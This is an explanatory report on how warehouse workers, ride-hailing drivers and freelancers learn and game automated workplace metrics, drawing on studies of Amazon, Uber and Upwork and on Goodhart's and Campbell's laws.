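# How Workers Learn to Game Automated Oversight, and What That Does to Measurement

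## What is automated oversight of work, and what counts as gaming it?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, score, reward or discipline work. Automated oversight is the part of it that records what people do and turns the record into a score. The program that does the scoring, called an automated scorer, can be as simple as a counter of barcode scans or as complex as a language model that grades text. The OECD brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen uses of algorithmic management software. Some instruct workers (for example, by drawing up shifts), some monitor them (by timing their work or analysing the tone of their calls), and some evaluate them (by setting targets, ranking staff on a leaderboard or punishing poor performance). Many of these tools don't use AI, but some do. In 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot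 in its staff's headsets. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, Patty tracks whether cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you".

People who know that a program is scoring them tend to work out what it counts and change what they do. Sometimes this improves their work and sometimes it only raises their score, and an employer who looks only at the score cannot tell which has happened.

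### From a scan to a sanction

An order picker walks the aisles of a warehouse with a handheld scanner and takes items off the shelves for customers' orders. The behaviour is finding an item and scanning it. The scanner stores a sensor record of the item's code, the picker's identity and the time. A program divides the number of scans by the hours worked to get items per hour, which is the metric, the quantity the system records. The program then compares the metric with a target, and as a consequence a manager or the software itself pays a bonus, issues a warning or ends the job. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), an ethnographic study of Amazon warehouses, describes this sequence as the usual one in warehousing, with managers using the scores as grounds for sanction or dismissal.

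The employer's goal is for the right goods to leave the building undamaged and on time. The employer uses items per hour as a stand-in metric because a scanner can count scans but can't record whether customers are satisfied.

"Automated" describes the recording and the division well enough, but a person can step in at every link of this chain. The picker can choose which orders to take, or scan an item twice, which changes the record but not the work. People can also influence the arithmetic, because somebody has to decide which minutes count as working time. Suppose a picker makes 80 scans in an hour, and a supervisor agrees to log 12 of those minutes as a scanner fault. The program now divides 80 scans by 48 minutes and reports a rate of 100 an hour. At the last link, a manager who likes the picker can let a warning lapse.

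### How common it is

The best representative figures come from surveys taken in 2024 and early 2025. The OECD brief, based on answers from more than 6,000 mid-level managers, reports that 90% of US firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD notes that these figures are high partly because the definition is broad. A firm counts as an adopter even if its only such tool is scheduling software.

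Countries differ much more in whether firms use scores to reward or sanction workers. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* that, in the same survey, 67% of firms in the United States use software to sanction poor performance, compared with 4% in the four European countries and 1% in Japan. The shares that use software to reward good performance are 83% in the United States and 13% in Europe. On average, then, scores have greater consequences for American workers than for European ones, which gives American workers more reason to study them.

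Surveys of workers give lower numbers. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU states. It found that digital systems track the working hours of 37% of EU workers, and software allocates the working time of 24%. Only about 2% work under every form of monitoring and algorithmic management the survey covered. Performance monitoring is closer to the subject of this report, and Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reports in *A new world of work* that 17% of European workers say a computer program monitors their performance to a large or some extent. For the United States, Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) cites two surveys.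 In one from 2024, 37% of workers reported productivity monitoring. In the other, which Gallup helped to field in early 2025, about 42% of employees reported at least a little electronic monitoring of their performance, and another 17% were not sure.

The manager and worker surveys can both be right despite the gap between them. A manager answers for a whole firm and can say yes if only one department is monitored, while workers answer for themselves and may not know what the software records. *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (Minotakis, 2026) cites a European Commission forecast that deployment in the EU would grow by 3% to 6% a year, so the 2026 shares are probably somewhat higher.

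### Five responses to a metric

Social scientists use the term "reactivity" for any change in behaviour that measurement causes, which may be good or bad for the employer. Validity is the degree to which differences in a score reflect differences in the thing the overseer set out to measure. In Scientific American's article, the management researcher Kirstie Ball asked employers, "Are you measuring what you think you're measuring?" If one warehouse picker scores 90 and another 70, the score is valid to the extent that the first does more of what the warehouse needs.

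Gaming is narrower than reactivity. It means raising the metric in ways that do not advance the goal, or that advance it less than the metric indicates. The order picker can respond to a target for items per hour in at least five ways, the first of which is not gaming.

| Response | Example | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | The picker learns the layout and walks less for each item. | It advances with the metric. |
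| Choosing easier tasks | The picker takes orders for small, light goods. | Colleagues pick what remains, more slowly. |
| Displacement (shifting effort or misconduct from recorded to unrecorded behaviour) | The picker stops dawdling between scans and skimps instead on the check for damage, which no device records. | Orders leave faster, and more of them come back. |
| Altering the record | The picker scans one item twice. | Nothing happens to it. |
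| Influencing whoever supplies the data | The picker talks a supervisor into logging a chat as a scanner fault. | Nothing happens to it. |

The second row is the least obvious case, because a picker who chooses easy orders does honest work and every scan is genuine. As an invented example, suppose a small item takes 30 seconds and a heavy one takes 60, and two equally able pickers share 80 of each. If they split the work evenly, each picks 40 small and 40 heavy items in an hour and scores 80. If the first picker takes 60 small and 30 heavy items instead, the second is left with 20 small and 50 heavy ones. Both still work for exactly an hour at the same speed, and the warehouse ships the same 160 items, but the first picker now scores 90 and the second 70.

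Workers can alter the record without a scanner. The management researcher Daniel Ravid told Scientific American that some employees tap the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch, so that the software logs them as active.

The boundaries are unclear in practice. Suppose the scanner drops ten genuine scans and the picker persuades a supervisor to add them by hand. The picker has influenced the supplier of the data, changed the record and raised the metric, but this is a correction because the score is now more accurate. Such corrections are common enough that Cheon and Erickson describe gaps between tracked and actual labour that people have to resolve. Or suppose a picker has spent months in the heavy-goods aisle, under a metric that counts a sack of dog food and a lipstick as one item each. When that picker starts to grab light orders, the tactic is the one in the second row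 of the table, but it offsets a distortion that was in the measure from the start.

People also disagree about what to call these practices. A manager may call a practice cheating, while a sociologist calls it resistance. Cheon and Erickson kept the word "tricks" from the workers they interviewed, although other scholars prefer the more neutral "coping strategies". *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers* (Zhang, Boltz and colleagues, 2022) compares two schemes for classifying what ride-hailing drivers do. One uses the categories of resisting the system, switching between systems and gaming the system, and the other uses compliance, engagement and deviance. A driver who keeps refusing certain rides is resisting under the first scheme and deviant under the second, although in theory an independent contractor may refuse any job. The paper also counts drivers' pooling of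 knowledge on online forums as "gaming". That is too broad for the definition used here, since a driver who has only read a forum has not yet changed any metric.

Gaming, by this definition, depends on how a metric relates to the overseer's goal, not on who is in the right. A picker who scans an item twice to make up for a toilet break is gaming the metric. But if the target left no time for toilet breaks, there may well be more reason to object to the target than to the extra scan.

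### Goodhart, Campbell and what they left open

The idea that a measure becomes unreliable under pressure is usually named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Central bankers had seen the money supply move in step with other quantities and hoped to use it to guide policy. When they tried, banks and borrowers adjusted, and the relation no longer held. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later, blunter wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

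The psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar rule in the 1970s from the evaluation of social programmes. Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to track. School tests, for example, can be informative when teachers teach the subject, but if they start teaching the test, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse. In the warehouse, Goodhart's law concerns the link between scan rates and well-filled orders, which may have been close before anyone attached a bonus to scanning. Campbell's law also covers the harm to the work itself, such as heavy goods left on the shelf because nobody wants to pick them.

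Both laws imply that a metric gets worse once it is used to judge or reward people, but neither specifies how much or how soon. Both would hold if the correlation between items per hour and correct orders fell from 0.8 to 0.7 after the bonus arrived, which would leave the employer with a useful metric, or if it fell to 0.1, which would make the metric nearly useless. The loss could begin in the first week or after years of practice. How much information is lost also depends on who games the metric. If every picker adds ten false scans an hour, the ranking of pickers stays the same, but if only some do, it may change. Calculating the loss requires a formal model, which neither law contains.

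### The machine shop

Workers responded to metrics in these ways long before software tracked their work. In the 1940s the sociologist Donald Roy took a job in a machine shop that paid by the piece and observed his fellow operators. He found that they restricted output every day in several distinct ways, whereas earlier researchers had treated loafing as simple inactivity. On jobs with a generous piece rate, operators stopped when they reached an agreed ceiling. On jobs with a poor rate, where no reasonable effort would earn a bonus, they slowed down and took the guaranteed hourly wage. They also altered the record by moving time on paper from one job to another, which they called chiselling, so that they could show a bonus rate on at least one of them.

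The ceiling protected workers against rate cuts. *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining* traces much of workers' hostility to incentive pay to past rate cutting and speed-ups. If an operator paid ten cents a piece doubles output, the day's pay also doubles, until management notices and cuts the rate to five cents. The operator then does twice the work for the old wage.

About thirty years after Roy, Michael Burawoy's *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) described work in the same factory. Operators earned incentive pay for output above 100% of the standard, and they called reaching their own target "making out". In the passages Minotakis quotes, some operators were content with 125%, while others were in a foul mood if they missed 140%, the ceiling everybody recognised. Workers disciplined colleagues who went over it. Foremen, whose job was to supervise the system, helped operators make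 out.

Holding output at 140% is not gaming in the strict sense, because it keeps the metric down, but it still damages the metric's validity. An operator who could have reached 180% reported the same figure as one who struggled to reach 140%, so management could not tell them apart.

In Social Science Space's interview *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace*, however, Burawoy recalled that industrial sociology had always asked why workers restricted output, whereas the puzzle on the shop floor was why they worked so hard for so little. In his book, he explains that making out was a game, and that playing it gave operators and managers a common interest in keeping it going. Winning relieved boredom and produced more parts, so the employer gained from a practice full of unofficial arrangements. An overseer who stopped all of these arrangements could therefore reduce output as well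 as gaming.

Unlike many people whom software now scores, Burawoy's operators knew the rule. The rate, the 100% mark and the ceiling were common knowledge, and experienced operators explained the game to newcomers, including Burawoy. Minotakis contrasts this with food-delivery riders, who try to guess which spot near a popular restaurant brings the most orders, or what ratio of accepted to declined offers will bring better ones.

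## How do drivers and freelancers work out what a platform rewards?

Platform workers have to guess what is rewarded because companies publish only part of their scoring rules. An Uber driver can see a star rating, an acceptance rate and the pay for each trip, but not how the app combines them when it picks a driver for the next passenger. Freelancers on Upwork, a marketplace for jobs such as programming and design, see a success score but not the full formula behind it. This lack of knowledge about the scoring rule among the people being scored is called opacity. Workers try to infer the rules by trial and error and by asking each other, but some of their conclusions are wrong.

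### From a long wait to a rule of thumb

Workers tend to start guessing what a platform rewards when they notice something they cannot explain. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, describe a session with 15 UK drivers, one of whom set out a typical train of thought. When offers dry up, the driver remembers having just turned down two trips, suspects that the system is passing over people who refuse, and takes the next trip whether it suits or not. The driver is acting on a guess within minutes, and can then compare notes with other drivers and decide whether to keep the rule.

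*Algorithm Sensemaking* (Möhlmann, Alves de Lima Salge and Marabelli, 2023) describes this learning using three terms from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. Enactment is trying something and seeing what happens, selection is settling on one explanation, and retention is remembering it for next time. Some drivers build their own tracking tools to do this, according to Knowledge at Wharton, because the app does not let them follow their results accurately.

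Even a careful driver has trouble testing the guess about refusals. In an invented example, the app ignores refusals, and waits average ten minutes but vary at random, so that about one in seven lasts longer than twenty. A driver who refuses two trips in a row once a day, five days a week, then has roughly an even chance each week of at least one such long wait after a refusal. The driver accepts the next offer, and later offers arrive at the normal pace, as they would have anyway. The driver then stops refusing trips and so never collects the evidence that would disprove the guess.

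Several things also change at once. The drivers in the session blamed their longer waits on an influx of new drivers, and the trip records that Binns and colleagues analysed show that waiting time rose. Anyone who became choosier in that period would have waited longer with or without a penalty for refusing jobs. The records slightly support the guess that refusing is penalised, since drivers whose hourly pay held up had somewhat higher acceptance rates. But the difference was small, and the cause could run the other way, because drivers who get better offers have less reason to refuse them.

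Some rules are much easier to learn. In 2017 the University of Warwick published an Uber driver's account of ignoring requests for UberPOOL, an unpopular service in which strangers share a car. After two or three days the requests stopped, and the driver had seen none for months. A POOL request either arrives or doesn't, and requests are normally frequent, so months without one are strong evidence of a rule. The driver also supposed that Uber meant this as a punishment, but the missing requests can't establish that.

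### Forums as shared memory

Most drivers have no colleague nearby to ask, so they turn to online forums. When one researcher asked ride-hailing drivers to introduce her to others, she got few interviews because most of them did not know any. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), an early study of how Uber and Lyft drivers responded to automated assignment and evaluation, shows that forums were already one of the places where drivers tried to make sense of it. UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management* reports on research by Emma McDaid, who found Australian drivers trading strategies on Facebook and Reddit and at early-morning coffee meetings.

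Newcomers have the most to gain from this store of advice, because experimenting on their own can quickly lower their rating. According to McDaid, Uber wanted a rating of at least about 4.5 or 4.6 stars, averaged over the last 500 trips. If a driver gets five four-star ratings and the rest are fives, the average is 4.99 over 500 ratings but only 4.5 over ten, at which point the driver may lose access to the app.

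Forums also preserve mistakes. Drivers whose trick seemed to work have more reason to post than drivers who saw no effect. A post may omit the city or how high demand was that night, and it stays online after the company has changed the rule. Agreement among dozens of drivers in a thread is weaker evidence than it looks if they all learned the rule from the same earlier post.

### Using what they learn

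*Algorithmic Management and Algorithmic Competencies* (2019), a qualitative study of Upwork users by Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi and Will Sutherland, describes workers first making sense of the platform's automated features and then using that understanding to circumvent or manipulate them. Workers circumvent a feature by avoiding it, for example by moving a conversation with a client to another messaging service. They manipulate a feature by changing its inputs, for example by timing the end of a contract to get a better score. Jarrahi and Sutherland treat this understanding as a professional skill. Knowing how the score works can help a freelancer present good work properly or make poor work look good.

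Researchers at Warwick Business School and New York University studied Uber drivers in the same years. Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson interviewed drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 posts from the forum UberPeople.net. They found that some drivers tricked the app into cancelling fares they did not want. Others accepted the first UberPOOL passenger and then logged off so nobody else could join the ride. Uber's records would show a shared trip, but the passenger had the car alone. Most of the drivers also ran rival apps and took whichever ride came first.

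In *Hands on the Wheel*, the conference paper from this project, Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017) sorted drivers' behaviour into guessing, resisting, switching and gaming. Drivers guessed because they had so little information. They believed, for example, that Uber stopped sending them rides when they came close to a bonus. That may have been true, but drivers also notice idle time more when they are close to a bonus. In *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms*, Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues (2021) supplemented the drivers' accounts with interviews with Uber executives and engineers, who knew the platform's design. They traced the drivers' responses to tensions over how to do the work, what it paid and whether they belonged to the company.

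### Logging off to raise the price

The best-known tactic from the 2017 study needed several drivers at once. Uber adds a surge fee to the normal fare when requests outnumber available drivers, to attract more drivers and put off some passengers. The app counts only drivers who are logged in, so if enough of them log off together, they create an apparent shortage and the price rises. They then log back on to collect the higher fare. In one UberPeople exchange, a driver told the others to stay logged off until the surge came. Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that Uber already knew because it happened every week.

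A driver who logs off alone mostly loses money, so it isn't obvious why anyone would join in. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, analysed the choice as a game between two drivers who share an average of between one and two customers. If both stay online they split the customers at the normal fare. If one logs off, the fare rises a little, and the driver who stayed online gets a customer for certain while the other takes whatever demand is left. If both log off, the fare reaches its maximum and they return to split the customers at that price. With a normal fare of $10, a maximum surge fee of $5 and customers who do not react to the price, their formula gives these average earnings per driver:

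| | 1.2 customers | 1.8 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay online | $6.00 | $9.00 |
| One logs off: earnings of the driver who logs off | $2.17 | $9.78 |
| One logs off: earnings of the driver who stays online | $10.83 | $12.22 |
| Both log off | $9.00 | $13.50 |

With 1.2 customers, the drivers face a prisoner's dilemma: staying online pays better whatever the other driver does, so both stay online, even though each would earn $3 more if both logged off. With 1.8 customers, logging off pays better whatever the other does. From about 1.6 to 1.7 customers, a driver gains by logging off only if the other does too, so a forum message giving the time to log off would help most in that range. If some customers instead give up as the price rises, logging off pays in a narrower range of conditions.

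Uber told the Washington Examiner's *Disrupting the Disruptors* that acting on this incentive was neither widespread nor allowed, and that the company had technical safeguards against it. Schröder and colleagues looked for signs of the behaviour in about 28 million Uber price estimates, which they recorded between 31 May and 25 June 2019 for 137 routes in 59 urban areas. At Reagan National Airport near Washington, where news reports had described drivers going offline, the surge fee spiked repeatedly in the late evening, and the spikes did not follow the number of seats on arriving planes. The researchers then searched the other routes for equally large and frequent jumps and singled out six places: two in New York and one each in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai.

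They concede that similar prices are not direct proof, but they think drivers probably caused the spikes. I am less sure about the six, because no count of arrivals rules out real bursts of demand there, and nobody outside Uber could see how many drivers were online.

### Shaping the customer's rating

On platforms where customers rate workers, workers can influence those customers. In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman compared two large platforms, which they called RideHail and FindWork. RideHail assigns drivers to passengers, while FindWork lets clients choose freelancers for skilled projects. On both, customers rate each job from one to five, and software turns the ratings into a score that affects who gets work next.

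Lindsey Cameron drove for RideHail, took notes on 112 rides as a passenger, interviewed 63 drivers (107 interviews) and held focus groups with 22 customers. Hatim Rahman worked and hired on FindWork, did 59 interviews with freelancers and 18 with clients, and obtained the messages from 200 projects the company picked at random. The introduction gives a total of 189 interviews, but the counts here add up to 184.

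Workers had the most freedom before a job began, when the customer knew little about them and could not yet rate them. Drivers phoned passengers, supposedly to confirm the pickup, and listened for a bad attitude. If they heard one, they cancelled or talked the passenger into cancelling to keep their own cancellation rate low. At airports, this also let them keep their place at the front of the queue. Some freelancers asked for a promise of five stars before they would start, and one offered a lower price in exchange. The platforms banned such conversations, but workers had seen no sign that anyone checked.

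Once work was under way, freelancers' tactics depended on the client's cooperation. One freelancer, sure that a client was happy with a half-built computer game, suggested closing the contract, exchanging ratings and opening a new contract for the rest. FindWork treated each contract as a separate project, so splitting a job could raise a freelancer's average. For example, a freelancer with one five-star project and one three-star project averages 4.0, but if the five-star project is split into four contracts, each rated five stars, the average rises to 4.6 for the same work. Another freelancer, who had failed to finish an app, refunded eight hours' pay and held back the source code until the client had given a perfect rating.

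Workers had few options after a job ended. They could file a dispute, which they expected to lose, and some drivers bought dashcams to refute false complaints. Others gave a passenger one star when they expected one star themselves, because they believed RideHail would compare the two ratings and disregard the complaint. They had no inside knowledge that it did. RideHail averaged the last 500 ratings, so getting one star instead of five lowered a driver's score by 0.008. In most cases the driver would have faced no consequences anyway, so the tactic seemed to have worked.

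These tactics make the average rating a poorer guide to the quality of service, because drivers screen out the passengers most likely to leave low ratings. Dashcam footage that disproves a false complaint, however, makes the record more accurate.

### When the company changes the rule

Until 2023 an Uber driver in the UK could work out their pay from the fare. The fare depended on distance and time, and Uber took a fixed share, most recently 25%, so the driver got £15 from a £20 fare. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by the summer. The fare and the driver's pay now varied separately from trip to trip. Binns and colleagues measured the change with records that 258 drivers had obtained under data protection law, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Drivers still received 75% of the fare on average, but the median was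 71%, and on single trips the share ranged from under half to more than the whole fare.

Drivers also lost a way to check Uber's cut when the company removed passengers' fares from their weekly earnings reports. Some drivers then asked passengers what they had paid, until Uber banned that too. One learned that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Uber kept half of that fare, but a driver who took half as its usual cut would have been far off. Comparing earnings with other drivers also became less reliable. Of 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more, so two drivers could accurately report their own results and still draw opposite conclusions about the new system.

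The researchers tested whether old knowledge still worked by training statistical models on one year's trips and using them to predict pay in another year, from more than 60 facts about each trip. They scored the models by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so the new system had patterns of its own that drivers could in principle learn.

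The score of −54 probably overstates how much drivers had to unlearn. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips, which should not have happened if the old patterns had vanished. Models of this type can make very large errors when an input changes meaning, and at least one field in Uber's files, the original fare, changed meaning in 2022 and changed back about a year later. Experienced drivers are unlikely to have made errors that large. The study's design also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand or in the number of drivers. The safer conclusion is that the fixed-share rule stopped working for individual trips and that drivers had to start learning again with less information.

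Workers' own tactics can prompt such changes. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, interviewed 37 managers of food and grocery delivery platforms and found that managers also learn. They notice a tactic, decide what sort of problem it is, and act. The researchers also ask whether workers end up strengthening the systems they are trying to resist. A trick that spreads through a forum helps more drivers, but it also becomes easier for the company to notice. Some platforms hide the rule from the start, as in Rahman's "invisible cage" study of freelancers.

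### What interviews can establish

Interviews are good evidence that a practice exists and of how it works. One freelancer's account of contract splitting, backed by the messages in which a client agrees to it, is enough to show that FindWork's score could be raised that way. Interviews also reveal reasons that logs don't record, such as whether a driver cancelled a ride because of a flat tyre or because they disliked the passenger's tone.

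These accounts are poor evidence of how common a practice is. Cameron looked for variety among drivers and recruited about half of them through channels such as Facebook groups and airport parking lots, so if 20 of her 63 drivers had described a trick, that would not mean a third of all drivers used it. People may exaggerate a clever tactic on a forum and hide it from a stranger who might report them. A driver's account also can't establish whether a trick worked, because the driver usually doesn't see what would have happened without it.

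Larger samples do not automatically solve this. *The Uber Game* analysed 9,355 threads from a drivers' forum, but thread counts measure only how much drivers talk about a tactic. The University of Waterloo's *Is algorithm control a double-edged sword?* reports a survey asking 621 American Uber drivers whether they intended to use workarounds, which some of them may never have done. Xu and Grant are developing a survey scale for the effort workers put into making sense of an algorithm, which would measure learning but not gaming.

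The 200 FindWork projects come closer to supporting an estimate of frequency. The company drew them at random from completed contracts, so the share in which a freelancer bargained over the rating would be a fair estimate for that platform in 2013 and 2014, though it would miss any bargaining that took place elsewhere. The equivalent for surge pricing would be Uber's log of when drivers went online and offline, compared minute by minute with ride requests.

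## How do warehouse workers raise a score without doing more of the work?

An Amazon warehouse worker's score is simpler than an Uber driver's, because it depends mostly on how many barcodes the worker scans and how quickly. Workers who understand this can raise their score by changing when, where or in what order they scan. Cheon and Erickson give the most detailed account of how they do it. Cheon spent a year from September 2020 following three online communities of Amazon workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord. In two later periods of about two months each, she read them for at least twenty hours a week. She also interviewed 16 members, who worked at 16 sites in 12 US states.

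As with the studies of drivers, these accounts can't show how common a trick is, and members of a forum where people trade tips are more likely than other workers to know them. Many of the people Cheon approached turned her down, some because they suspected she worked for Amazon. She interviewed no managers and had no access to the warehouses or to company data, so the study can't show what any trick did to output or accuracy. The researchers also expect that their interviewees kept some tricks to themselves.

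### What the scanner records

The main metric is units per hour, which workers call their "rate". In the forums, workers said the standard was a little over 200 items an hour for newly hired pickers and 420 in peak season. A second metric, "scan to scan", is the time between one scan and the next. A third, "time off task", is the total of the longer gaps. Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), internal instructions for the JFK8 warehouse in New York, count a gap once it reaches five minutes. A worker who accumulates 30 to 59 minutes gets a first written warning. An hour or more in a single day leads to a final warning, and two hours lead to dismissal.

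In a 2024 letter to the charity Oxfam, Amazon wrote that it has no fixed quotas and compares employees with their peers, which allows for changes in stock or season. It said that managers talk to people who are consistently in the bottom 5%, and that fewer than 0.5% of front-line employees lose their jobs over performance. The workers' numbers don't necessarily contradict this. A target based on colleagues' recent speed may change from month to month, but on any given day it looks like a quota to the picker. One interviewee said that even 99.6% of the rate counted as underperformance unless the manager accepted an excuse.

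Some workers learned about the tracking by accident. One wondered in his first week how managers knew the number of packages he had handled, and preferred searching online to asking them. Another assumed that the computer tracked everything, until her job changed to bringing empty crates to other workers. She noticed that nobody scanned her badge any more, asked why, and learned that managers entered this work by hand. The interviewees rarely learned this from colleagues, because the pace of work and the distance between stations left little chance to talk.

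The crates were an example of what Amazon calls indirect work. Only four jobs produce a steady stream of scans: receiving goods, stowing them on shelves, picking them and packing them. Restocking stations and training newcomers produce almost none. One interviewee who trained others had to enter a special code because the record would otherwise have shown her doing nothing.

### Getting a better route

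A picker's scanner shows which item to collect next. The program behind it is supposed to share the work out fairly, but some routes are slow because the items lie far apart. According to one picker, people who got such a route logged out and waited about five minutes, until the program assigned it to somebody else. When they logged back in, they probably got a better one. Treating differences in pickers' rates as differences in speed assumes that good and bad routes even out, and this form of cherry-picking breaks that assumption.

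A picker who waits to avoid a bad route soon makes up the lost items. In an invented example, a picker manages 160 items an hour on the bad route and 240 on the next one. Waiting five minutes means picking about 13 fewer items, and the better route makes up for them in ten minutes. The warehouse loses five minutes of work, and a colleague still has to walk the bad route. Amazon defends peer comparison by saying that colleagues usually face similar conditions, but this trick makes their conditions less similar.

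Another worker chose tasks by size, taking a large batch of chocolate bars first and leaving heavy goods such as popcorn machines for later. This order raises the rate early in the shift, but it can't by itself change the rate for the whole shift. Suppose 120 chocolate bars take 15 seconds each and 30 popcorn machines take a minute each (invented figures again). The picker collects all 150 items in an hour in either order, but after half an hour the screen shows 240 items an hour if the bars came first and 60 if the machines did. Managers can follow the rate live, so the trick misleads a manager who assumes that the rate so far is typical of the shift. It also raises the final rate if the shift ends before the picker gets to the popcorn machines and someone else has to collect them.

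### Scans that no longer prove anything

In normal picking, the worker scans a crate, then the shelf location, then the item. The location scan proves that the worker is at the shelf only if that barcode exists nowhere else. One interviewee used the printer on a laptop cart to copy the barcodes of locations and items, and could then scan the copies one after another while standing still. Workers call this virtual picking. The interviewee explained that pickers otherwise have to keep repeating the same trips to follow the computer's instructions. If the worker collects all the goods in one well-planned round, the trick may save walking. But if the worker scans the copies before the round, the record shows goods in a crate while they are still on the shelf.

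A stower described a similar trick for identical goods. Stowers are supposed to scan each copy of a book, put it on the shelf and scan the shelf before starting on the next copy. With ten copies, this stower instead scanned one copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then put all ten on the shelf in a pile.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each book takes 6 seconds in the intended sequence, with 2 for the two scans and 4 to put it away. Ten books then take 60 seconds. With the trick, the scans still take 20 seconds but shelving the pile takes only 15, for a total of 35. The stower's pace rises from 600 books an hour to about 1,030, a real gain because all ten books reach the shelf.

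The trick changes what a scan means. A stower is supposed to scan the shelf after putting a book there, so that the scan confirms the book is in place. With the trick, the record lists ten books on the shelf after 20 seconds, though none are there yet. If the pile holds only nine, the record stays wrong until somebody checks the shelf or a picker comes for the tenth. The stower acknowledged that the trick depends on counting correctly. The stower also said that Amazon's "biggest issue" was a mismatch between its internal inventory and its online store, which is the kind of error a miscount produces.

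The trick saves 25 seconds per pile, but it can cause miscounts that other staff have to find and correct. If each correction takes five minutes, the warehouse still saves time as long as the trick causes fewer than one extra miscount in every twelve piles. The stower's rate goes up either way, though a manager could trace the mistake because an internal app shows who put goods into each location.

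Amazon has treated very fast scanning as a warning sign. In France, its software flagged stowers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, an indicator the company internally called "Stow machine gun". Amazon explained that people who store goods that fast may not be inspecting them properly or keeping a safe posture. *Employee monitoring* (2024), from the French data protection authority CNIL, announced a €32 million fine, imposed partly because CNIL considered this flag and two measures of inactivity illegal. Amazon offered to retire the flag. But ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2025 France's highest administrative court found the indicators lawful and reduced the fine to €15 million, objecting instead to Amazon keeping the data for 31 days.

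The flag would not have caught the stower in the invented example, who scans a book every two seconds. A minimum time between scans can catch stowers who rush, but a stower can scan at a normal pace and still shelve nine books instead of ten.

### A few more minutes of rest

Other tricks hide breaks. The stower who batched books had an arrangement with a friend at a nearby station. When one of them left, the other walked over after two or three minutes, picked up the absent worker's scanner and stowed one item. The item does go on the shelf, but the trick breaks the assumption that the person logged in to a scanner is the one using it. With the five-minute setting at JFK8, an eight-minute absence counts as time off task, but a scan in the middle splits it into two four-minute gaps, neither of which counts. The interviewees thought the limit was lower, at two to five minutes. Sites may have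 used different settings, or workers may have been cautious about a limit they couldn't see.

Pickers opened a menu on the screen before going to the toilet. The program treated an open menu as a sign that someone was using it, so the time did not count towards the gap since the last scan.

The other method exploits how the program times breaks, from the last scan before the break to the first scan after it. Normally a worker has to come back early enough to find and handle an item before that first scan. One interviewee described preparing two items until each needed only its final scan, then scanning one when the break began and the other on returning. That way, the worker didn't have to use any of the break to handle the next item.

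### Delays that are nobody's fault

A scanner can record a ten-minute gap between scans, but not the reason for it. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports that Amazon told the French authority such gaps typically have three causes: a technical problem, an employee who needs help with the task, or excessive unauthorised breaks. Only the last is misconduct. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees complained that lost time counted against them when scanners suddenly logged them out or conveyor belts stopped. One also said that the rate includes time spent on paid breaks. If so, a picker with two 15-minute breaks in ten hours of paid time has to work about 5% faster for the rest of the shift to make up for them.

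Amazon told Oxfam that it excuses time spent in the restroom, getting water or talking to a manager. It had also changed the measure in June 2021, announcing in *Update on our vision to be Earth's Best Employer* that it would average time off task over a longer period for "more signal and less noise". Averaging helps with random faults, because over many weeks everyone loses roughly the same amount of time to them, but it does little for someone who always works at the station with the bad scanner.

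That worker has to explain the gaps to a manager, who decides whether to remove them. Under JFK8's guidelines, managers start with the person who has the most time off task and subtract any "true barriers", such as labour-tracking problems. In the interviews, the result depended heavily on the manager. One worker sometimes got a warning even after explaining a 20-minute gap. Another, whose work the system had logged as an hour-long break, felt lucky to be on good terms with management.

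One interviewee said that managers can edit an employee's activity record, and that some hide hours to improve their own throughput, which is total volume divided by total hours. This raises the figure for the same work by reducing the hours counted, as logging a chat as a scanner fault does. No managers took part in the study, so this allegation rests on what their subordinates saw or heard.

A trick can make a record more accurate if the record was already wrong. Suppose a stopped conveyor delays a picker by 12 minutes and the manager refuses to exclude that time from the picker's rate. If the picker recovers the 12 minutes through virtual picking, the final rate is closer to the picker's normal speed than it would otherwise be. But the picker can keep using the trick after recovering the 12 minutes. The trick also helps only the workers who know it, and they aren't necessarily the ones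 with the most delays.

### Do the tricks suit management?

Adapting Burawoy's idea of work games, Cheon and Erickson argue that workers who use most of these tricks deceive the tracking system but accept the goal of a high rate, so Amazon has little reason to stop them. They make an exception for practices such as faking a phone's location to clock in from elsewhere, which they regard as a refusal to play the game.

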